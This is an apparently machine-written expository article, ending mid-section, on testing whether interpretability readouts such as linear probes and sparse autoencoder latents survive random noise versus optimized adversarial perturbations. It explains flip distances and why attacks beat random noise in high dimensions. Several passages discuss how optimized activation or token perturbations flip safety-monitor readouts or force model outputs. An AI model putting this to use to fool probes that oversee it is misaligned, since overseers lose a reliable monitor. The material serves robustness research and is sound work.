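# Random and adversarial perturbations as baselines for testing the robustness of internal features

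## Internal features and what it means to disturb them

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Much of it studies features, which are properties such as "this text is in French" or "this request is harmful" that a researcher can read from the network's internal state. A safety monitor that relies on such a reading is of little use if the reading changes whenever the text or the internal state shifts slightly, so researchers test features by disturbing the network and reading them again. They either disturb it at random or use an optimizer to search for the most damaging disturbance, and the same feature often passes one test and fails the other.

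### Activations and features

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, the embedding, for each one. A stack of layers then processes these vectors, and the numbers the layers compute are the model's activations. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the model's main channel as a residual stream. At each token position, the stream holds a single vector, the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from that vector through a linear projection and adds its output back in. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models, such as 768 in GPT-2 small, an old model still popular for experiments, and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

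Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating the whole space, and the layers' weights to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A single coordinate therefore need not mean anything, so researchers look for meaning in directions instead. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that features correspond to directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature has a linear direction, from a weak version, in which some do. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which several language models represent on a circle.

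The weak version is hard to refute, but it gives no assurance about any particular feature. How well a linear classifier detects a feature can depend heavily on how the researcher defines it. Lee and colleagues cite a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, where linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. The same kind of classifier reached 99 percent when the researchers defined the classes as "my stone" and "your stone" instead.

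### Readouts: probes and sparse autoencoder latents

A readout is the function that turns an activation vector into the feature's value. The simplest is the linear probe. A researcher collects activations from texts that have the property and texts that lack it, then fits a weight vector w to distinguish the two groups. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the probe as learning a hyperplane that separates them.

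Take an activation of only three numbers, h = (1, 2, 0.5), and a probe for French with weights w = (2, 1, 2) and a threshold of 3.5. The probe multiplies matching entries and adds the products, which gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 5. Since 5 exceeds 3.5, the readout is "French".

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies readouts without labelled examples. It is a small network that re-expresses each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) write the encoding of an activation h as z = φ(Wh + b), where W and b are learned and φ sets most of the results to zero. Each entry of z is a latent, which researchers label after looking at the texts that activate it. The natural threshold for counting a latent as on is zero. One common choice of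 φ keeps only the k largest values, so a latent can turn off because other latents' values have risen above its own, even if its own raw value has not changed.

The third readout is the plain projection of an activation onto a direction. Researchers often use the same direction for steering, which means adding it to the activations to change what the model writes.

### Flips and the two kinds of test

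A flip occurs when the readout crosses its threshold. The margin is the readout's distance from the threshold before any disturbance, which is 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 in the French example. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang et al., 2026) studies rewordings that turn a model's correct multiple-choice answer into a wrong one. It calls the margin "decision reserve" and measures it as the correct option's lead over its closest rival. In Qwen3-32B, using this margin alone to rank harmful rewordings above harmless ones gave a score of 0.869, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

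A margin is in the readout's own units, though. Multiply the probe's weights and threshold by ten and the margin becomes 15, while every verdict stays the same. The flip distance avoids this, because it measures the disturbance and not the readout. It is the size of the smallest perturbation δ that produces a flip:

r* = min ‖δ‖ such that h and h + δ lie on opposite sides of the threshold

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, use this definition for classifiers in general and count a point that lands exactly on the boundary as flipped. For a linear probe, r* is the margin divided by the length of w. In the example, w has length 3, so r* = 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. A push of that size straight against w lowers the value to 3.5. The same size of push along the first coordinate lowers it only to 4, and a push of any size along (1, −2, 0) leaves it at 5. Hu and colleagues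 prove more generally that displacements of equal length can give a linear readout different values, so length alone does not determine what happens to the feature.

An average-case test draws perturbations at random and reports how often the readout flips. That frequency is the flip rate:

p(ε) = the probability that h + δ flips the readout, when δ is random and has size ε

In three dimensions, if every direction is equally likely, a push of size 1, twice the flip distance, flips the French probe exactly a quarter of the time. Pushes smaller than 0.5 never flip it. The flip rate stays below one half at any size, because a push and its opposite can't both carry a linear readout over its threshold.

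*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives a formula for how often a linear classifier's answer stays the same under Gaussian noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every coordinate, the formula implies that the answer flips with probability Φ(−r*/σ), where r* is the distance to the decision boundary and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Non-linear readouts need an approximation or many samples. Han and colleagues report that small image classifiers needed around 10,000 draws per data point before the estimate settled. If 100 draws produce no flips, the true flip rate could still plausibly be almost 3 percent.

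A worst-case test searches for the perturbation that changes the readout most within a stated limit. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares worst-case with average-case robustness. Worst-case robustness at a point is 1 if no perturbation within the limit changes the answer and 0 if any does, while average-case robustness is the probability that the answer does not change. The worst-case figure can never exceed the average-case figure, and it is much coarser. In a comparison by Han and colleagues, 1 percent of the region around one point gives the wrong answer and 99 percent of the region around another does, but a worst-case test scores both points 0.

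The search may also miss the smallest perturbation that flips the readout. An attack that succeeds at size 0.8 therefore shows only that the flip distance is at most 0.8, and a failed attack doesn't rule out a small flip distance.

Both tests can produce a distance. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines robustness to random noise as the largest radius at which random points on a sphere around the input keep the input's label with a chosen high probability. A tester can compare that radius directly with r*.

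### Where a disturbance enters and how to measure it

A perturbation can be applied to the input tokens, the input embeddings or the activations of some layer, and its size means something different in each case.

Tokens are discrete, so testers measure changes to a text by counting edits. Li and colleagues use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, and allow their attack one change. They assume that edit distance roughly tracks distance in meaning, although inserting the word "not" can reverse a text's meaning with a single edit. Edits can also come from ordinary typing errors rather than a random generator or an optimizer. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that such errors shift what linear probes detect at the final token position, and that moving the readout to a position downstream of the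 error closed 95 percent of the gap.

An embedding perturbation adds a vector to the embeddings of the input tokens. The result usually doesn't match any real token, so nobody could type it. Testers usually measure the perturbation's size with an Lp norm, which Wang and colleagues use to limit perturbations of a classifier's input. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. When a text has many tokens, the tester also has to state whether the limit applies to each embedding separately or to all of them together.

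The common way to disturb a layer's activations is to add a vector of chosen length. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) write the perturbed activation as x + αd, where x is the original activation, d is a direction of length 1 and α is the size of the perturbation. The value of α is hard to interpret without a reference distance, and they report that two real activations at the layer they perturb, the sixth, are 81.59 apart on average. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets the size of each perturbation as a multiple of the activation's own length.

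Another option is to rotate the activation towards d while keeping its length fixed, so the size of the perturbation is measured as an angle. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tried both straight pushes and rotations in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. Rotating a real activation towards a random direction barely changed the model's output until the angle reached about 40 degrees, which moves the vector by about two thirds of its length.

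How far the simple geometry of the French probe applies also depends on where the perturbation enters. If it is added directly to the vector that the probe reads, the flip distance is the margin divided by the length of w, and the rest of the network has no effect. If it enters earlier, every layer in between transforms it first. Hu and colleagues tried to predict failures by treating the answer margin as a linear function of the activations halfway through Qwen3-32B. This gave a ranking score of 0.683, worse than using the margin alone. Combining the margin with the size of the displacement at that depth and its later growth raised the score to 0.907.

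### Two questions under one name

Everything so far concerns whether a readout survives a disturbance. Researchers also use the same experiments, and often the same word, "robustness", to study how strongly the model's output responds when they push the activations along a given direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, call the strength of this response "sensitivity" and describe it as "the inverse of robustness". Researchers measure it by the change in later activations or in next-token probabilities, without a probe or threshold.

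In this test, a large response to a perturbation along a feature's direction is evidence for the feature. The test is based on superposition, the conjecture that models store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. Computing with overlapping features creates interference, so in theory the network must damp small perturbations in arbitrary directions while letting those along true features through. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this prediction in six language models. They fitted an exponent that equals 2 if the response depends on no particular set of directions and exceeds 2 if the model responds more to certain single directions than to mixtures of them. The exponent was about 2.3 for directions built from contrasting prompts ("He ran home" against "She ran home") and about 2 for random directions.

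The same experiment can support opposite conclusions depending on which of the two questions is being asked. Suppose an optimizer searches for the small perturbation at an early layer that most changes later activations. Someone testing a monitor would call this an attack and treat its success as a sign of fragility. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe the same search as a way to find features, because the directions it returns often steer the model in interpretable ways. It is safer to reserve "robustness" for how well a readout survives a perturbation and "sensitivity" for how much the output responds.

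Sensitivity is weaker evidence for a feature than it looks. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of SAE features behind a model's personas, observes that a large enough push in almost any direction visibly changes the output. Heimersheim and Mendel had reported that pushes towards another real activation change GPT-2's output sooner than pushes in random directions. A later note on their post expresses less confidence in that result, because Lee and Heimersheim found that both kinds of push subtracted part of the original activation. This subtraction may explain much of the difference.

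### Why neither test is enough by itself

Readouts usually pass the mild test and fail the optimized one. When Li and colleagues had a language model replace one word with a synonym, none of the SAE latents they had selected switched on or off. When an optimizer chose the replacement token, it could switch off about 90 percent of them in the main experiment. The latents may be reliable in everyday use but breakable by an adversary.

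If the French probe's weights are replaced with random ones, rescaled to length 3, and the threshold is set so that the margin is again 1.5, the new readout represents nothing. Its flip distance is still 0.5, and under pushes that favour no direction, it flips as often as the real probe at every size. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem on random and worst-case noise holds for any linear classifier, whatever the source of its weights, and the gap it describes between the two kinds of noise widens with the number of dimensions. In a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, both a real feature and a meaningless readout can pass every random test and fail every optimized one.

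## Why random noise and optimized attacks disagree in high dimensions

In three dimensions, a random push of twice the flip distance flips the French probe a quarter of the time. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of many mid-sized language models, a random push of the same relative size flips a linear probe less than once in 10²⁵⁰ draws. An optimized push succeeds at the flip distance in both cases. The gap between random and optimized pushes therefore depends only on the number of dimensions, not on how good the feature is.

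### The gap for a linear readout

A perturbation δ changes a linear readout with weights w by w·δ = ‖w‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between δ and w. An optimized attack points δ directly opposite to w, so the readout flips once ‖δ‖ reaches the flip distance r*, which is the margin divided by ‖w‖.

A random push has no reason to line up with w. Take a vector u of length 1, with every direction equally likely, and rotate the coordinate axes so that the first one lies along w. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1, and no axis differs from any other, so each square averages 1/d. The component of u along w therefore has a typical size of 1/√d. When d is large, its distribution is very close to a normal one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. A random push of length L then flips the readout with probability

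p(L) ≈ Φ(−√d · r* / L)

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

Suppose d = 4096, the weights have length 1, the margin is 2 and the activation has length 80. An optimized push of length r* = 2, or 2.5 percent of the activation's length, flips the readout. Since √d = 64, a random push of the same length typically changes the readout by only 2/64, or about 0.03. A random push of length L flips the readout 1 percent of the time when √d · r* / L = 2.33, the point that cuts off 1 percent of a normal distribution, so L = 128 / 2.33, or about 55.

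| Length of random push | Share of the activation's length | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | effectively 0 |
| 20 | 25% | less than 1 in 10 billion |
| 40 | 50% | 0.07% |
| 55 | 69% | 1% |
| 80 | 100% | 5.5% |
| 128 | 160% | 16% |

The ratio of 55 to 2 is √d / 2.33, or about 27, and it does not depend on the margin, the weights or the meaning of the feature. If an optimized push flips a linear readout and random pushes of the same length never do, the tester has learned only that d is large.

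*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* proves the relation with explicit bounds, which put the ratio of noise length to attack length between about 20 and 44 for a 1 percent flip rate at d = 4096. It also reports measurements on a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 4s from 5s in 784-pixel images scaled to length 1. Attacks flipped the classifier at an average length of 0.08, while random noise needed a length of 0.97 to flip it 1 percent of the time. The measured ratio is about 12, which matches the predicted √784 / 2.33. The noise was also longer than the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other digit, which was 0.72.

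The same arithmetic affects how much ordinary accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that, for linear regression on Gaussian data, this loss vanishes as the dimension grows if the model only has to withstand all but a fixed small share of random perturbations, but remains if it has to withstand every perturbation. Because robustness to random noise requires almost no loss of accuracy in high dimensions, passing a random test is weak evidence that a feature is special.

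### Searches that are only partly adversarial

Fawzi and colleagues studied semi-random noise, which lies between random and optimized perturbations. They draw a random subspace of m dimensions and look for the smallest perturbation inside it that changes the classifier's answer. When m equals the input dimension d, this is an ordinary attack, and when m = 1, the search is limited to one random line.

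For a linear readout, only the part of w that lies inside the subspace helps the attacker. By the same argument as before, that part has length of about √(m/d) · ‖w‖, so the flip distance within the subspace is about

√(d/m) · r*

In the example, a search confined to a random quarter of the dimensions succeeds at length 4 instead of 2. With 41 dimensions, 1 percent of the total, it succeeds at about 20, far below the 55 that purely random pushes need for a 1 percent flip rate. For m ≥ 250, the theorem bounds the true distance to within about 15 percent of the value given by the law for most random subspaces. The distance varies much more along a single random line, and half of all such lines need a push of about 190 or more.

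A little optimization therefore makes a perturbation much more damaging. A test can be partly adversarial without using gradients, since drawing many random perturbations and keeping the most damaging one is a weak form of search.

The law also holds for nonlinear readouts if the decision boundary is flat enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the largest ball that touches the boundary at a point while staying entirely on one side of it. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest such ball anywhere along the boundary. Their theorem requires

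κ ≤ 0.2 · m / (ζ · r* · d)

where ζ is a constant of at least 1 that depends on m and on how much certainty the tester wants. For single random directions in the example, the radius has to be at least 40,960, more than 500 times the activation's length.

The condition is so strict because a random push moves nearly all of its distance sideways, parallel to the boundary. To reach a flat boundary at distance r*, it typically has to travel about √d · r*, or 128 in the example. Over a sideways distance s, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends by about s²/(2R). With s = 128 and R = 40,960, that is 0.2, a tenth of the flip distance. A more sharply curved boundary could bend towards the activation, so that the random push crosses it much earlier, or bend away, so that the push never crosses it.

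Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on LeNet with small images and on VGG-F and VGG-19 with ImageNet photographs, all standard networks in 2016. The ratio of the measured distance to √(d/m) · r*, averaged over 1,000 images per network, stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 for every network, down to subspaces with 1 percent of the dimensions. These results are now dated, and they do not include single random directions, for which the curvature condition is hardest to meet. Fawzi and colleagues also plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundary instead of measuring κ, which is difficult in high dimensions. The slices looked almost flat except where the boundaries of several classes met.

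### From a flip rate to a flip distance

A tester can also run the argument backwards and predict what an attack will find from how often noise causes errors. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate and call the resulting error rate μ. For a linear model, the distance from the clean input to the nearest error is

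distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

This is the flip-rate formula Φ(−r*/σ) solved for r*. The dimension n does not appear in it, but the typical length of the noise grows with n, because a vector of n independent coordinates with standard deviation σ has length about σ√n.

In their example, a linear model makes errors 1 percent of the time under noise with σ = 0.1, so the nearest error lies at distance 0.23 from the original input. The noise has a typical length of only 0.17 in three dimensions, but 5.54 in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a small colour image in the CIFAR-10 dataset. With the same 1 percent error rate, the nearest error is then more than 20 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy image is.

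The formula also shows that passing a random test is weak evidence against nearby errors. Suppose 100 random pushes of length 55 all fail to flip the readout in the earlier example. The true flip rate could still be almost 3 percent, which would put the flip distance at 1.6. The test therefore can't rule out an attack shorter than 2, the length actually needed. Ruling out nearby errors by sampling soon becomes impossible. Ford and colleagues calculate that, under very strong noise with σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error could be more than 5 units away.

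For nonlinear models, part of the argument rests on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which requires no assumptions about the model. Let E be any set of points where the model errs, and let μ, below one half, be the probability that a noisy copy of an input lands in E. The median distance from a noisy copy to E is then at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ), with equality exactly when E is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. So at a given error rate, no boundary gives a larger median distance to error than a flat one.

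The inequality limits how far the noisy copies are from an error, but not how far the original input is. For example, suppose a readout in 3,072 dimensions stays on inside a ball of radius 5.71 around the original point and switches off outside it. Noise with σ = 0.1 flips this readout about 1 percent of the time, the same rate as for the linear model. Most noisy copies lie close to the ball's surface, as the inequality requires, but the original point is 5.71 from the nearest flip, compared with 0.23 in the linear model.

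Experiments can show whether real networks resemble the half-space or the ball. For image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Ford and colleagues compared the noise level that caused a 1 percent error rate with the distance to the nearest error found by projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack takes repeated steps along the gradient and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the permitted region. Most test images lay close to the linear prediction for the half-space.

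One exception was a CIFAR-10 model trained on adversarial examples, whose errors were farther away than its behaviour under noise predicted. Another, trained the same way on handwritten digits, resisted small attacks but classified only 78.2 percent of images correctly under noise with σ = 0.3, against 96.9 percent for an ordinary model. Individual images also varied. For one ImageNet photograph, the linear model predicted an error of a particular class at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong class counted, the attack found an error at 0.024.

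These networks are also old, and none of them is a language model. Comparing noise with attacks is still useful for checking an attack that fails. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that earlier work had shown only to hide the gradient from the attacker, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. If the rate at which noise flips a readout implies a flip distance of 2, but an attack finds no flip at length 10, a failed search is a more likely explanation than a robust feature. The same link between noise and distance underlies randomized smoothing, a method for certifying classifiers.

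### Attacks that enter earlier in the network

Attacking the vector that a linear probe reads is hardly worth doing, because the tester can calculate the flip distance directly. This distance depends only on the probe's margin and the length of its weight vector, regardless of what the probe detects or how the network computes it. If an optimizer returns a larger distance, it has failed to find the smallest perturbation that flips the probe.

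The same division gives the flip distance of a sparse autoencoder latent that turns off when its own value falls to zero. If the autoencoder keeps only the k largest values, the weakest active latent turns off when an inactive one overtakes it. For each inactive latent, a tester divides the gap between the two values by the length of the difference between their weight vectors, and the smallest result is the flip distance. Fawzi and colleagues use the same expression for the distance between two classes of a linear classifier. The calculation still requires no search, and it uses only the autoencoder's weights and the activation, so the result doesn't describe the rest of the network.

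An attack that enters upstream, at an earlier layer or at the embeddings, does involve the network. Let x be the earlier activation and g the part of the network that turns x into the vector h = g(x). A small perturbation δ at x changes h by approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the rate at which each number in h changes with each number in x. The readout then changes by w·(Jδ), which equals (Jᵀw)·δ. From upstream, the probe therefore behaves like a linear readout with weights Jᵀw, and to first order

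r* ≈ margin / ‖Jᵀw‖

With a margin of 2, a readout with ‖Jᵀw‖ = 4 flips after an upstream push of about 0.5, while one with ‖Jᵀw‖ = 0.25 needs a push of about 8. Both might have the same flip distance at their own layer, but the layers in between amplify the changes that matter to the first feature more than those that matter to the second. An upstream attack can measure this amplification, which the margin leaves out. Computing Jᵀw takes one backward pass.

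Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, prove a lemma that testers can use to judge when this formula is reliable. For a step along the gradient, the relative error in the predicted change of the function is at most the largest relative change in the gradient within a radius equal to the step's length. A tester can check this roughly by recomputing Jᵀw at the perturbed point. If the two vectors are similar, the first-order distance is probably close, although the gradient could still have changed elsewhere within that radius.

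Moving the perturbation upstream also tends to widen the gap between random and optimized pushes, because an attacker who can change the activations at every token position has more directions to choose from. With 100 tokens and 4,096 activations per token, the perturbation has 409,600 dimensions. If the first-order formula still holds over these distances, a random push has to be about 275 times as long as an optimized one to flip the readout 1 percent of the time.

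Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, measured how much control these extra dimensions give. He let an optimizer change the activations of the first *a* tokens of a random text, immediately after the embedding layer, and asked it to make the model continue with a particular string of random tokens. The longest string it could force with a 50 percent success rate grew in proportion to the number of attacked tokens:

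t_max = κ · a

Here κ is a property of the model, not curvature. In Pythia-70M, a small open language model, the activations of one token controlled about 24 output tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, they controlled 119 or 128, depending on which experiments went into the fit. Across the Pythia family, it took between 15 and 24 activation dimensions to control one output token. Microsoft's Phi-1 needed about 48, so this ratio varies more across models than it does within the Pythia family.

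Attacks on the input tokens themselves were much weaker. In Pythia-70M, the attacker had to replace about eight tokens to control a single output token. A token offers roughly 50,000 choices, while its activation vector contains 512 adjustable numbers. Fort predicted from this difference that token attacks would be about 500 times weaker, and he measured a factor of around 200. He takes the rough agreement as evidence that adversarial vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the dimensions an attacker controls and the dimensions of the output.

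By that measure, a yes-or-no readout is easy to attack, because fixing it takes one bit of information, compared with about 16 for an output token. However, Fort did not attack internal readouts or limit the size of the perturbation. In one of his illustrations, the optimizer changed individual activation values by as much as 8. His law describes how many separate outcomes an attacker can control with a perturbation of any size, while the flip distance measures the smallest perturbation that achieves one. The largest model in the study had 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

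### A random readout fails the same attack

The linear derivation also holds for random weights, as the meaningless version of the French probe showed. That version was designed to have the real probe's margin, but random readouts are usually easy to flip even without that adjustment. Consider the same activation of length 80 in 4,096 dimensions, and a readout with a random weight vector of length 1 and a threshold of zero. Across random draws, the readout's value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 80/64, or 1.25. About 89 percent of such readouts have a margin below 2, so an optimized push of length 2 can flip them. The readout in the worked example has a margin of exactly 2, which makes it harder to flip than most random ones.

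The result extends to networks whose weights are all random. Bubeck and colleagues proved that in two-layer networks of this kind, a single gradient step about √d times shorter than the input usually flips the sign of the output. Such a short step is enough because the output and its gradient both have size around 1, while the input has length √d, and the network is almost linear over distances much smaller than √d. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves a similar result for deeper random networks in which each layer is smaller than the last. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers other multi-layer networks, and *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers convolutional ones.

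A network with random weights has learned no features, so its vulnerability to attack cannot come from fragile learned features. A successful attack on a trained feature is therefore expected and does not by itself show that the feature is fragile. The perturbation size at which the attack succeeds could still be informative, but only when compared with the size required to attack other readouts under the same conditions.

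### Where the linear picture fails

The linear approximation is usually more reliable for attacks than for random noise, because attacks are much shorter. In the worked example, the attack is 2.5 percent as long as the activation, while the random push is 69 percent as long and may land where the network behaves quite differently. Over that longer distance, curvature too small to affect the attack can determine the result of the random test.

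For a curved readout, a random push of length L shifts the value by ½L²c on average, where c is the readout's second derivative averaged over all directions. If c is −0.0013, a random push of length 55 lowers the readout by about 2 on average, which is its whole margin above the threshold. Roughly half of random pushes then flip the readout, although the linear formula predicts 1 percent. The same curvature along the attack direction changes the effect of the length-2 attack by less than 0.003. If c is positive, random pushes move the readout away from its threshold and almost never flip it.

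There is some evidence of such shifts in language models. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) reports that random changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning systematically shift the average output of the model's modules. Correcting for the shift recovered a substantial part of the lost performance. A linear module can't turn noise that averages zero into an average shift, but changes to a prompt may not average zero once the model has embedded them, so the result doesn't prove that curvature is responsible.

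The shape of the network's response also causes departures from the 1/√d rule. On activation plateaus, the output barely reacts to small pushes, so the gradient is a poor predictor of what happens further out. Hu and colleagues got poor results when they treated the answer margin as linear, which suggests a similar problem. The rule also assumes that random pushes favour no direction. If the noise is concentrated in a few directions, the relevant dimension is closer to the number of those directions than to d.

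A nonlinear readout can also be much harder to attack than any accurate linear one on the same data. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* gives an example with four-pixel images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. The vertical images are also very slightly brighter. A linear classifier can separate the two kinds perfectly, but only by using the brightness, and in the illustrated case a perturbation of length 0.1 changes its output. A quadratic classifier that detects the line's orientation is just as accurate and needs a perturbation of about 0.71. High dimension explains why attacks are shorter than random noise, but the length of an attack also depends on the readout, so a small flip distance may reflect a readout that relies on a weak cue.

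Researchers have not settled how far dimension explains the vulnerability of trained networks. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same images to a range of resolutions, which changes the number of dimensions while roughly preserving the content. Attacks on classifiers needed less distortion as resolution rose, and forcing one chosen wrong answer took only slightly more distortion than forcing any wrong answer. The trend agrees with the geometric account, but the best-known proofs behind that account did not apply because they assume that each class of images is spread smoothly through the space of possible images. The team found that real classes occupy a fraction of the space that shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, so robust classifiers remain possible in principle. This finding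 does not affect the Gaussian inequality, which concerns noise that the tester adds and makes no assumption about the images.

Networks trained for the same task also differ in how well they resist attacks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates the dimension of the set of images that a network assigns to a class. Among ImageNet models, those with lower-dimensional sets resisted attacks better, and their sets lay farther from random images. This is a correlation across a handful of models, but it suggests that how easy a network is to attack depends on what it has learned as well as on the size of the space it works in.

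## Deciding which disturbances a robustness claim must cover

A claim that a feature is robust is incomplete unless it specifies a set of disturbances and a rule for summarizing their effects. Changing either can reverse the conclusion.

Earlier studies of concept bottleneck models, image classifiers that first predict a list of named attributes and then choose a class from the attributes alone, disagreed about whether the bottleneck makes a classifier more robust. According to Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, the studies had measured different things. One scored the final class, and the other measured the stability of the attributes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues disturbed computer-generated images either by adding a small vector to the generator's internal code or by switching attributes on and off. On bird species, the bottleneck model changed its answer more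 often than an ordinary classifier at every strength of both disturbances, although only the difference for five switched attributes was statistically significant. On a dataset with ten classes, both models changed hardly any of their answers.

The summary rule can matter as much as the disturbance. Suppose the linear readout from the previous section, with 4,096 dimensions, weights of length 1 and a margin of 2, is tested with pushes of length 20 in every direction. The mean absolute change in the readout's value is 0.25. One percent of pushes change it by more than 0.80, and the largest possible change is 20. The readout looks safe if the tester reports the mean or the 1 percent tail, but the maximum is ten times the margin. Which figure matters depends on where the disturbances come from, especially whether anything steers them towards the readout.

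### Rounding errors during inference

Some disturbances arise from running the model. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so a sum can change slightly when its terms are added in a different order. On graphics processors, that order depends partly on how many texts they process together. The same text can therefore produce slightly different activations on a busy server than on a quiet one.

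Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how batch size and number format affect probes. The study ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B on batches of 4, 8 and 16 texts, in float32 and the less precise bfloat16 and float16. Khatri trained 768 probes to classify film reviews by sentiment or text messages as spam. Each probe was trained on activations produced under one configuration and tested on activations produced under the others. Khatri compared accuracy across configurations and counted how many individual classifications changed.

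When the probes read the last token of the prompt, 0.076 percent of verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300. Under float32, changing only the batch size changed no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons. Under bfloat16, it moved the activations by about 1 percent of their length. In the worked example, that would be a push of 0.8, which is too small in any direction to flip a readout with a flip distance of 2. Rounding errors can flip verdicts only for activations very close to the threshold.

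Verdicts changed more often when the probes were applied to text the model had generated. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8 percent differed between configurations. A rounding error sometimes changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the two runs then continue with different texts. When the recorded tokens matched, only 0.15 percent of verdicts changed, compared with 12.9 percent when they did not. A robustness claim about the same text therefore needs a different figure from one about the same prompt, even though the rounding errors are the same.

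Most of these changes did not show up in accuracy. At the twentieth token, accuracy changed by an average of only 0.31 percentage points, because roughly as many verdicts flipped in one direction as in the other. To check whether a monitor is stable, a tester should compare its verdicts text by text.

For rounding errors, an average-case test is the right evidence, preferably one that uses the server's own noise. Khatri found that this noise tends to be larger in directions where real activations vary more, so noise of equal size in every direction would not reproduce it. An adversarial attack adds little, because rounding errors are not chosen to change the readout. Khatri's results may be too favourable for safety monitors, because they cover only two simple tasks and small batches, and Khatri expects probes that must raise very few false alarms to be more sensitive to this noise.

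### Changes in the data

A probe trained on one kind of text is often used on another. This differs from adding a perturbation to an activation because the new text may have a different correct answer, so the tester has to count the probe's errors instead of changes in its output.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. They kept the amount of training data constant and changed where it came from, moving from the test dataset itself to a single dataset for a different task. Their score equals 1 if the probe ranks answers by reliability as well as possible and 0 if it does no better than chance. These are the average scores for Llama-3.1-8B on three datasets of questions with short answers:

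| Source of the training data | Probe on a middle layer | Probe on the top layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Several other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The two probes look similar when the training and test data match, but they differ much more when the data don't match. A simple baseline, the probability the model assigned to its own answer, scored 0.57 throughout because it needs no training data. The middle-layer probe beat this baseline only on the dataset it was trained on. On tasks with long answers, its score fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12.

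Linear probes trained and tested within each dataset could still do well, so the activations still contained the information, but their relationship to correctness had changed. Neither a noise test nor an adversarial attack can detect this failure if it only tests points near the activations of the original texts. Detecting it requires labelled examples of the new kind of data.

The scoring method may explain some of the drop. When a language model judged the answers, the middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.68 to 0.45 for one dataset from a different task, a smaller relative loss than in the table. Stacey and colleagues also acknowledge that their settings mix changes in topic, answer length and difficulty. The scores do not fall steadily down the table, so passing a supposedly harder shift may not guarantee passing an easier one. It is safer to report each dataset separately, with the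 worst result beside the average.

### Training pressure and deliberate attacks

Many researchers doubt that worst-case tests matter when nobody is trying to break the feature. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (*Probabilistically Robust Learning*, 2022) argue that training against the worst case overcompensates for rare events because it ignores how likely each perturbation is. In the worked example, fewer than one in 10 billion random pushes of length 20 flip the readout. Unless someone searches for one, a monitor will probably never encounter it.

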